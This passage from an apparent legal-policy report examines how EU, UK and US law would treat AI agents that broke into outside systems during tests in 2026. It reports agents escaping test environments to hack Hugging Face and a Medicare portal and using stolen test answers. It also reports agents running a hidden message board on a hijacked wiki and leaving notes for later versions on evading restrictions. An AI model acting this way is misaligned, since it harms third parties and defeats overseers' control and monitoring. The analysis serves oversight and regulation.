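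An AI system can have three roles in a cyber attack. It is the target when someone steals a model's weights, a tool when a criminal uses it to search a company's network for flaws, and the source when it breaks into a statistics portal without being told to. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, makes similar distinctions: AI systems can misbehave badly without any attacker, attackers can craft input that makes a system do what they want, and attackers can use the systems directly.

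Existing law works best when a person uses AI as a tool. A criminal who breaks into a company with a model's help commits the same offence as one who uses any other software. The model's developer has few duties under cybersecurity law to prevent this, so its safeguards depend mostly on company policy. In April, for instance, OpenAI opposed restricting models that can aid attacks to a small group of approved partners and proposed equipping trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

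The law also covers many of the ways AI systems can be attacked. Stealing a model's weights is a crime, the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models, and California requires developers to publish how they protect their weights. But when an AI agent is the source of an intrusion, there may be no outside criminal to prosecute, and the developer's duty to secure the model may not require it to prevent the model from harming others.

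OpenAI's agents also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, so OpenAI was their victim as well as their operator. An ordinary duty to secure that infrastructure might have made it harder for the agents to get out.

### What the EU's cybersecurity laws cover

The NIS2 Directive is the EU's main cybersecurity law for important organisations. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many were late. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health, banking and digital infrastructure. They must manage the risks to the computer systems they use. For the most important of them, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

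AI development is not on the directive's list, but a frontier developer can be covered because of something else it does. Google and Amazon are covered as cloud providers. OpenAI and Anthropic might also count as cloud providers because customers use their models over the internet, or as search engines because their chatbots search the web. The list also includes research organisations that work towards commercial products, which fairly describes an AI laboratory. However, the directive generally applies to research organisations only if they are established in the EU, and the largest laboratories do most of their research in the United States.

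Even if NIS2 covered an AI developer, it would be unclear how far the developer's duties extended to harm its agents did to outsiders. The directive's security measures concern the operator's own network and the services it provides. They must also limit the impact of incidents on "other services", which is the closest NIS2 comes to a duty towards outsiders. A regulator could argue that this wording applies if an agent first took over part of its developer's network, as happened at OpenAI. The argument would be much weaker for the Medicare breach, where an agent did slight damage elsewhere while OpenAI's own systems ran normally.

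The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products rather than organisations. It covers hardware and software placed on the EU market that connect to a device or network, and requires manufacturers to design them securely and fix their vulnerabilities. Under the text adopted in 2024, reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most other duties from 11 December 2027. The Act covers a developer's desktop or phone app and the remote processing the app depends on, but mostly does not cover a model that customers use purely as an online service.

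One requirement in the Act protects outsiders: a product must minimise its negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. The agent in the Medicare portal did not affect availability, because it read files without interrupting any service. The requirement also covers only products on the market. The agents at Hugging Face ran partly on an internal research prototype, which OpenAI has since decommissioned, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*. The requirement therefore does not apply to that prototype, and neither does the AI Act's power to withdraw a model from sale.

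### The British bill and the voluntary standards

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update regulations from 2018 that, like NIS2, protect essential services. As introduced in November 2025, it adds data centres, firms that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. A frontier developer might be covered if it runs a large data centre in Britain or supplies a model that hospitals cannot do without, but training a dangerous model would not be enough. The bill would also let ministers add activities by regulation, so they could extend it to AI development without a new act.

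Reports differ on how firmly ministers intend to change the bill. Infosecurity Magazine reported the October amendments as announced, while Tech.eu wrote that the government was exploring how to strengthen parts of the bill to better protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks. In both accounts, the changes would help the organisations that an agent might attack. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also appealed to developers to investigate unexpected behaviour and not to release systems whose risks they cannot control.

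Stronger defences for potential victims are still worth having. Services Australia had a vulnerability it did not know about and did not detect the intrusion, and these are the failures that NIS2 and the British bill are meant to prevent. But the agents' other victims included companies too small for either regime to cover, and volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot employ a security team.

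ETSI, a European standards body, published the standard EN 304 223 on 15 January 2026. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) describes 13 principles for securing AI systems across five phases, from design to end of life. The standard addresses attacks on AI, such as corrupting a model's training data or hiding commands in the material it reads. It covers development, so it applies at an earlier stage than the Cyber Resilience Act, but ETSI wrote it for systems intended for real-world deployment, a description that fits GPT-5.6 Sol better than it fits a research prototype.

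EN 304 223 is voluntary, but governments can make such standards binding. Since 4 March 2026, Australia has required makers of smart devices to meet security standards based on an earlier ETSI document, and it could do the same with EN 304 223. Even then, a developer could comply fully and still have no rule about whom its agents may approach.

The United States has no general federal cybersecurity statute for private companies. Cybersecurity duties apply to particular sectors, and companies in other sectors rely on voluntary documents such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which any organisation, including a frontier developer, may use. NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile, a guide to applying the framework to AI. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), the profile was a preliminary draft in January, with a public draft and a final version still to come.

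The draft profile covers securing AI systems (AI as a target), using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI (AI as a tool). It doesn't cover an organisation's own agent attacking someone else, because its purpose is to help organisations manage AI's effects on themselves. NIST's AI centre came closer to addressing this problem. On 8 January it asked the public how to constrain and monitor an agent's access to its surroundings, and it had already published examples of agents using their tools to cheat on tests.

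*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the think tank IAPS, had recommended that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum agree on the most important activities for frontier developers and write a detailed catalogue of controls for each. The ten practices of October 2026 cover part of what it recommended, but in too little detail to serve as a catalogue.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover a frontier developer? | What it offers against an uninstructed intrusion |
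|---|---|---|---|
| **NIS2** | In force; many national laws came late | Only through another activity, such as cloud services | Better-defended victims |
| **Cyber Resilience Act** | Reporting from September 2026, most duties from December 2027 | Yes, for apps and other products on the market | Little if the model is unreleased |
| **UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill** | Still a bill in October 2026, when ministers floated changes | Only as, for example, a data centre operator or critical supplier | Better-defended victims |
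| **EN 304 223** | Published January 2026; voluntary | Yes, for systems meant for deployment | Secure development, but no limits on an agent's conduct |
| **NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and AI profile** | Framework published in 2024, profile in preliminary draft in January 2026; both voluntary | Any organisation may use them | General controls that a developer can adapt |

### Why a US hacking charge would probably fail

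At a Senate hearing in September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI, they would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him and then several lawyers who explain why the replacement makes such a difference.

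The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal hacking law. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information. Mondaq's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI* explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, does not treat collecting data from websites open to everyone as unauthorised access, but has found liability where defendants got round passwords or blocks on their IP addresses. By that standard, lack of authorisation would be easy to prove in the worst cases of 2026, such as the one in which agents took control of a server at Hugging Face.

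It is harder to say who accessed the computers. In August the Ninth Circuit ruled that under the CFAA, access is by a person, not an agentic tool. Masnick (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit* that the challenge is determining which person. Hugging Face counted about 17,000 actions in under two days, with little or no human direction. A prosecutor might choose whoever started the test, or the company as a whole.

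Either defendant would deny intending the access. The Justice Department requires its prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after the attack. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

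When an employee breaks into a computer system, courts can attribute the employee's guilty intention to the employer. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find such an intention in anything that isn't human, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. If he is right, courts could not attribute a guilty intention to a company for its AI's break-in unless a person there had one.

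A company cannot always blame its software, however. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much faster than he had expected. He said he had meant no damage, but in 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction under the CFAA because he had intended the program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic did not intend that, since they told their agents to break into targets that the companies believed were their own.

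Some lawyers have looked to recklessness instead. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) notes that one CFAA offence already contains a recklessness standard, and suggests that a company could face liability under it if it switched off a model's safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside. This reading is too broad, because the offence requires someone to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that results.

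A better argument concerns future breaches. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it had not known what its agents might do. After three or four such incidents, he thinks, another can hardly happen without the developer's knowledge. But prosecutors normally have to prove what a defendant knew about a particular act. Anthropic found six intrusions in 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. A developer that ran as many tests again under the same conditions could expect more intrusions, but it would have little reason to expect one in any particular run.

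Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks a prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness, which he describes as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Criminal lawyers usually call that degree of certainty "knowledge". By Calo's test, OpenAI's missed warnings in May look careless rather than criminal. Some courts have let jurors combine what different employees knew, as one did in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. But even together, the security team and the managers in July knew only that agents had been reaching the internet, which would not show that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face.

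### The same test under British law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 defines the act of hacking more broadly than US law does. A person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer. Someone who starts an agent causes a computer to perform a function, so a British court would have less trouble than an American one deciding who acted.

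The mental element is at least as strict as in the CFAA. The defendant must know that the access is unauthorised when causing the computer to act. For the more serious offences of impairing a computer or creating a risk of serious damage, recklessness about the consequences can be enough, but the defendant must still know that the act itself is unauthorised. The result is therefore much the same as in America.

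AISI's July test is a good case to apply the law to, because a British body ran it. The institute assumed that its agents would leave outsiders alone, so it did not know of any unauthorised access when it started the runs. Its legal position would have been different if staff had seen an agent attacking an open-source project and then restarted the run with the same instructions. They would have known what the agent was likely to do next, although knowing about one attack does not by itself prove an intention to cause another.

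If liability depends on what staff know, a developer that watches its agents closely is more exposed than one that does not, which discourages monitoring. Courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids the truth as knowing it, but a company that never bought enough monitoring may appear only to have been saving money. Hacking law is therefore a poor way to make developers watch their agents, and a duty to monitor would have to come from another source.

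### Negligence and consumer protection

Civil claims need less proof, and the experts in The Straits Times think them more promising. Mondaq mentions suing under the CFAA as a possible route. But the victim must show a violation of the Act, which again raises the problem of intent, and the Act bars claims for negligent software design. Ordinary negligence law is more suitable. The victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss.

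The outcome of a case would depend largely on what the developer could have foreseen. Calo expects OpenAI to benefit from the lack of precedent, but he expects later defendants to be unable to use that argument. OpenAI's position may be weaker than he suggests, since NIST's AI centre had published its examples of cheating agents months before the breach. None of them showed an agent attacking another company for answers, but they did show the motive. Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, written for companies that use agents, already assumes that an agent will eventually hack something on its own. A company whose lawyers have read that advice will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an attack.

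Tokson notes that some people would hold developers liable for an escaped agent even if they had taken all reasonable care. Victims would then not have to argue over whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. But neither rule has much effect if nobody sues. Most victims in 2026 suffered modest losses, and suing a frontier developer is expensive. On 31 July Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that companies should be accountable for mistakes that lead to cyber attacks, but that his own would not take legal action for the time being.

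State attorneys general can act before any victim sues, under consumer-protection statutes that generally prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices, often without requiring proof of intent. California announced an investigation in early September, after the letter from 15 states and Alabama's subpoena. Dempsey notes that California's subpoena of 30 September referred to "incidents" in the plural. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was also monitoring how the AI industry complies with California law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI called the suit unfair.

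The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar prohibition nationally. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have been the investigation's original subject. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed think the FTC could treat an agent's unauthorised hacking as an unfair or deceptive practice.

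A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Hugging Face's users had no control over OpenAI's tests, so they could not have avoided an injury. It is doubtful that they suffered a substantial one, since Hugging Face found no tampering with public models and datasets. The FTC would therefore have to argue that substantial injury was likely. The deception theory avoids this difficulty if a developer told customers that it tests dangerous models in isolation and then failed to do so.

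The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of this prohibition, although Johnson's experts speak of fines. It would instead obtain an order governing the company's conduct and could seek penalties if the company violated it. Such an order could require sealed tests and regular audits, but it would apply only to the developer named in it.

### Three ways to join the regimes

Legislators could extend cybersecurity law to frontier developers, write a separate AI law that defers to cybersecurity law where the two overlap, or rely on existing law.

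Extending existing cybersecurity law to AI developers would use regulators, inspectors and vocabulary already in place. The EU could add AI development to the sectors under NIS2, and British ministers could use the powers in their bill. But adding developers without changing the duties would mainly make them guard their own networks better. To protect outsiders, legislators would also have to require developers to contain their agents, and find inspectors who understand AI models. According to NIST's notes from cybersecurity practitioners, their training has limited overlap with that of AI specialists.

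Criminal law could also be extended. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to bring "AI agent operators" under the CFAA. The same article dates the Medicare breach to September instead of June, so its account of the bill needs confirmation. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. Congress could meet that objection by punishing anyone who recklessly lets software of any kind break into a computer. But it would have to define recklessness narrowly enough to spare a shop whose rented AI sales agent happens to get into a competitor's database.

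A separate AI law can address what cybersecurity law omits, such as how a model behaves in a test. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists security testing for frontier systems among the measures in the Great American AI Act. The EU already has a rule of deference between AI and cybersecurity law. It treats a high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements as also meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so the manufacturer does not have to prove compliance twice. This rule helps where the laws overlap, but the 2026 incidents fell mostly into a gap between them, where there is no second rule to defer to.

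Relying on existing law requires no new legislation, and the California suit shows that it can move within months. Judges can also adapt "reasonable care" to agents faster than a legislature can amend a list of controls. But somebody has to be harmed first, and then somebody has to sue. That may be acceptable for AI as a tool, and for most attacks on AI as a target, because the attacker's guilt is not in doubt. For uninstructed intrusions, it leaves developers to learn their duties one judgment at a time. Such intrusions need a rule on containment and monitoring that applies before release and protects outsiders, and whether it appears in a cybersecurity statute or an AI statute matters less.

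### Ordinary security, or duties for everyone

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks the content of such a rule already exists in ordinary security practice. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) argues that some of the world's largest technology companies neglected basic precautions when they tested AI on systems connected to the internet, and did not notice most of the incidents until long afterwards because their monitoring was inadequate. On this view, AI's involvement makes the problem look newer than it is. Thousands of professionals also already know how to follow rules based on such practice and check compliance with them. Practitioners similarly asked NIST to build its AI profile on existing frameworks and identify what is new.

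The argument fits Anthropic's cases almost perfectly, since checking the connection would have been routine. It fits the Hugging Face breach less well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that the agents combined credentials leaked online with previously unknown vulnerabilities. Replacing leaked credentials is ordinary practice, but a company cannot fix a flaw it does not know about. EFF could answer that security teams plan for unknown flaws by dividing networks and monitoring traffic, so that one flaw does not expose the whole network. But those teams do not usually expect the attackers to be hundreds of cooperating programs that the company itself started.

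The Medicare breach is the hardest case for EFF's position. The agent was researching public spending, and few security manuals would have led OpenAI to treat it as a potential intruder. Ordinary security practice includes the right controls, such as minimal access and close monitoring, but a company has to know which of its activities need them. That judgement depends on how agents tend to behave, which conventional security practitioners have little experience with.

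OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint of 21 October, would spread the duties more widely. It proposes that governments require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, the services that host and run models, the organisations that offer models or AI applications to end users, and the users themselves. It also calls for governments to modernise cyber defences and strengthen public institutions. The company says this is urgent because defenders have a temporary advantage, a "defender's window", before advanced attack capabilities become widely available.

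There is a good case for involving other parties as well as the developer. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents first entered an application run by a customer of Modal, and in Anthropic's cases an outside firm had supplied the test environment. Each of these parties controlled something the developer did not. A hosting company, for instance, may be the only one able to see that a customer's rented machines have begun scanning other people's systems.

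The main danger is that when four groups share a duty, the one best able to prevent the harm could use the others' responsibility as an excuse. By contrast, in 2023 the American and British cybersecurity agencies and partners in 17 other countries issued guidelines that called on AI developers to take primary responsibility for security instead of pushing it down to users, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) explains. If Services Australia had been under a duty to secure its portal, OpenAI could have pointed to the unrepaired flaw and argued that the agency was partly to blame. The blueprint also asks for requirements on developers, and OpenAI acknowledges that AI systems can create risks when they act beyond their intended boundaries. But OpenAI is proposing duties for its own customers and victims, and it has an obvious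 interest in how a court would divide the damages.

In August, OpenAI published an open letter on collective cyber defence whose signatories included Google and Anthropic. A critic replied in CPO Magazine that governments should pay for basic security measures, such as taking industrial controllers off the public internet, dividing networks and keeping backups, before paying to add AI to insecure infrastructure. The blueprint partly addresses this objection, since it mentions weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among the problems to fix.

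The blueprint's wording would also need to change before it could become law. A duty to secure "the systems they control" resembles the one in NIS2, and a developer could claim to have met it if no outsider had broken in. To cover the 2026 incidents, the law would also have to require developers to keep their agents out of systems the developers do not control. Hosts could have a narrower duty to stop an intrusion once they see it, and users would be responsible for the access they choose to give an agent.

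## Reporting incidents under AI law and cybersecurity law

When one company's agent breaks into another company's server, both companies may have to report it. Cybersecurity law mostly puts the duty on the organisation whose systems were breached, while AI law puts it on the developer. The victim's duties are more settled than the developer's, which are newer. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* notes that under British and EU data-protection law, victims must notify a breach in the same way whether the intruder is a person or an agent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting duties for developers of general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several US states have since adopted their own.

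Nearly every deadline starts when somebody knows something, but the laws differ on what that person has to know.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
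| **EU Code of Practice** | Signatories, to the AI Office | Serious incidents, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | The signatory learns that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
| **California, SB 53** | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
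| **New York, RAISE Act** | Frontier developers, to the state | Critical safety incidents, as in California | The developer determines that one occurred | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| **NIS2** | Organisations in listed sectors, to a national authority or response team | Incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | In force through national laws |
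| **Cyber Resilience Act** | Manufacturers, through a single EU platform | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security | The manufacturer becomes aware | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later | Since 11 September 2026 |
| **CIRCIA (US)** | Critical infrastructure companies, to CISA | Substantial cyber incidents that they experience | The company reasonably believes that one occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Depends on CISA's final rule |

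Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies have to report only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later set May 2026 as its target for the final version. The New York entry follows the summary from Governor Kathy Hochul's office when she signed the law. Under that wording, a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report, whereas CIRCIA's deadline starts running when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

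The laws also differ on whether harm must already have occurred. The AI Act covers incidents that have led to one of the listed harms, while NIS2 also covers incidents that could have led to harm. CIRCIA covers only incidents that the reporting company itself experiences. Even if it applied to a frontier developer, the developer would have nothing to report when its agent attacked an outsider, unless the agent had also compromised the developer's own systems, as happened at OpenAI.

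The Code of Practice requires more of its signatories after the first report. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, they must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. They must also send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### Did European law require OpenAI to report?

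OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but experts disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (Lawfare, 2026), concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the European think tank cep, concludes that the breach itself probably fell outside the reporting duty. The dispute is over which models the duty covers and which harms count.

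Küsters reads Article 55 as applying only to models on the market, and points to the Act's exemption for testing before release. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and even on Küsters' reading, Article 55 would cover a model that customers in the EU could already use. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases.

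The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, offer some support for Andrš. Recital 97 excludes a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A test in which an agent obtains another company's private data may well affect people's rights, in which case the exclusion would not apply.

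The incident must also have "directly or indirectly" led to one of the four kinds of harm in the table. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined. Nobody died or fell ill because of the Hugging Face breach. It is doubtful that a platform for sharing models qualifies as critical infrastructure, and the disruption was hardly irreversible, since Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. Rebuilding servers costs money, but probably not enough to count as serious harm to property.

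The remaining category is infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so this category could apply if the private data included personal data that someone had failed to protect as the law requires. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data.

The Code strengthens the case for reporting, because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches makes little sense unless such breaches can be serious incidents. OpenAI signed the Code, so it would have struggled to argue otherwise, but a developer that had not signed could still insist that only the Act's four harms count.

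The Act was therefore relatively easy to apply to the Hugging Face incident, because it involved a model that may already have been on sale, and agents took control of another company's server and obtained private data. A later incident could involve only an unreleased model and cause no damage, which would make the Act harder to apply.

A second OpenAI case comes close to this. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months in about 18,000 posts. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, the Commission said it had received an incident report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. That date matters because OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they spoke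 publicly about it.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds that none of the harms in the Act's definition clearly fits the wiki. Hennis suggests that OpenAI filed anyway partly because it had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more. The Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to file in doubtful cases. But a company under less scrutiny might not have filed, and might have had a good argument that it didn't have to.

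### The narrower American definition

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a *critical safety incident*, which has four categories. Three require harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

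*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the deception category to the Hugging Face incident. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. This could count as deception, but they may have used every available means without hiding anything. The condition that the test was not designed to elicit the behavior is arguably met, because OpenAI designed it to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and the losses were limited.

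Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the outside investigators described the agents' unauthorised message board. The board may strengthen the case that there was deception, but it does little to resolve the doubt about catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials have since said the breach did not meet the state's threshold.

A developer may need a full investigation to find out whether its model deceived it, so the definition makes the duty to report depend on facts that officials would want the report to help uncover. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that could change how officials understand the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure. They think the burden would be acceptable because state laws require so little in a report. California requires the date, a short description,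 the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

The industry's main objection is the volume of reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones. It calls for precise thresholds and argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report, but the problem is real for some kinds of event, such as blocked connections, which agents may run into many times a day.

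Successful intrusions are much rarer, and an agency could easily have read a short report on each of the six runs that Anthropic found. Requiring a report whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission would avoid most of the Forum's objection and cover all the intrusions of 2026.

### What a faster clock would have changed

If all these rules had covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches and required OpenAI to report them, the reporting period for Hugging Face would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. It might have started slightly earlier, because Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation* reports that staff found evidence in system logs over the weekend of 18 July. The period for Medicare would have started by 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach.

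| Deadline | Hugging Face, from 20 July | Medicare portal, from 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| **24 hours** (NIS2 warning) | 21 July | 13 August |
| **72 hours** (New York, CIRCIA) | 23 July | 15 August |
| **5 days** (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | 25 July | 17 August |
| **15 days** (California) | 4 August | 27 August |
| **What OpenAI did** | Contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, went public on 21 July | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September |

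OpenAI could have met all these deadlines in the Hugging Face incident. In the Medicare incident, its email came two weeks after even California's deadline, but hardly any of the rules clearly covered that breach. The agent read internal files without taking personal data or interrupting the service. The closest fit is therefore the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, though the incident may not qualify. It does not meet California's definition. NIS2 and CIRCIA would have put any duty on the victim, and neither applies to an Australian agency. Australia's planned duty to notify the government might fill this gap.

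Who receives an incident report matters as well as the deadline. The AI laws in the table require developers to report to an authority in Europe or the United States. OpenAI could have reported the Medicare breach to authorities in Brussels or Sacramento on time, and Services Australia might still not have known about it.

If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach as soon as it had a record of it, the 83-day delay would have been only about a third shorter. In the Hugging Face case, even a report made within one hour of a deadline clock starting on 20 July would have come a week after the agents had finished. TNW observes that a system that relies on the developer to notice an incident first is weak when the developer misses it.

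Counting the reporting deadline from when a developer *should* have noticed an incident would give companies a reason to look for incidents, but it would also lead to disputes over log entries that someone might have read sooner. Such a rule would have changed little in May, when OpenAI staff first saw agents on the internet, because there was no serious incident to report yet. A duty to report near misses, which GovAI recommends, could have applied about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, though the receiving agency might not have understood the report.

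A reporting deadline set by the calendar applies whether or not a developer knows of an incident. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for less urgent events, and California already requires large developers to send summaries of the risks they have assessed from internal use, by default every three months. Lawmakers could also require developers to search past test runs for intrusions, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

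Because a search requires records, GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must keep and to make it easier to trace an agent to its operator. Küsters gives a reason to include network records, noting that at OpenAI the first signs staff could act on came from infrastructure data rather than the models' written reasoning. He argues that a warning sign that appears across millions of runs sets off too many alarms to be useful.

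### Hard cases for the definition of a control incident

The US agencies' definition of a control incident would cover more than most of these laws do. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, had proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and cases in which AI use or malfunction caused harm. The agencies' October definition does not require harm, but it excludes actions that the operator or an adversarial source directed.

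A criminal who hides a command in text that an AI agent reads is directing the agent, but planted text need not contain a command. Suppose someone publishes a false notice that a company has invited the public to attack its servers, and an agent doing research reads it and starts an attack. The person who wrote the notice clearly caused the attack without telling the agent to carry it out. This is a control incident if "direct" means "instruct", but an ordinary attack that uses an AI system as a tool if it means "deliberately bring about". The first reading is better for reporting, because a developer will usually know what its agent did long before it knows who wrote the notice and why.

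Agents can also leave themselves instructions. According to Mondaq, Reuters reported that during earlier testing an OpenAI agent left notes for later versions of itself on how to work around the company's restrictions. A later agent that followed the notes would be acting on text no person had written. If such notes counted as outside instructions, an agent could cause its own misconduct to be classed as an outside attack by writing down the plan first. The definition of "adversarial source" should therefore exclude the operator's own agents, past or present.

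Anthropic had told Claude that its test was a simulation. An agent that sincerely believed this would think every company it encountered was part of the exercise. The break-in still counts because the definition depends on what the agent did, and a real company was outside the test's implied limits whatever the agent believed. The developer therefore doesn't have to prove what the model believed before reporting the incident. Under California's definition, the belief could determine whether the break-in counts, since an agent that thinks it is following the rules is not deceiving anyone. The belief should also influence the developer's response. A sincere mistake calls for better instructions and closing the connection to real systems, while an agent that recognises a real target and carries on may need retraining.

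The malicious code in AISI's test never entered the open-source project because the maintainer refused it. Under the US definition, the event was still more than a near miss, because the agent had already taken significant uninstructed actions against a stranger. NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but did not, which describes the refusal well. The Code pairs near misses with serious incidents, so its test is how close the event came to serious harm. Developers could therefore correctly describe the same event differently on each form.

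An open connection that no agent uses is even harder to classify. No agent has misbehaved, but an intrusion was reasonably foreseeable, so it would be a near miss under the US definition. Every run in such an environment could count as one, including thousands in which the agent just did its task. A developer could sensibly report the faulty environment once and state how many runs it affected. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies may aggregate reports, which would allow this.

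The Code requires signatories to consider near misses but does not require them to report any. Hennis finds that near misses matter when a company identifies risks, updates its report on a model, and reassesses its framework. Developers that follow the Code should therefore already have much of the information that a mandatory reporting system would collect.

### One form for several authorities

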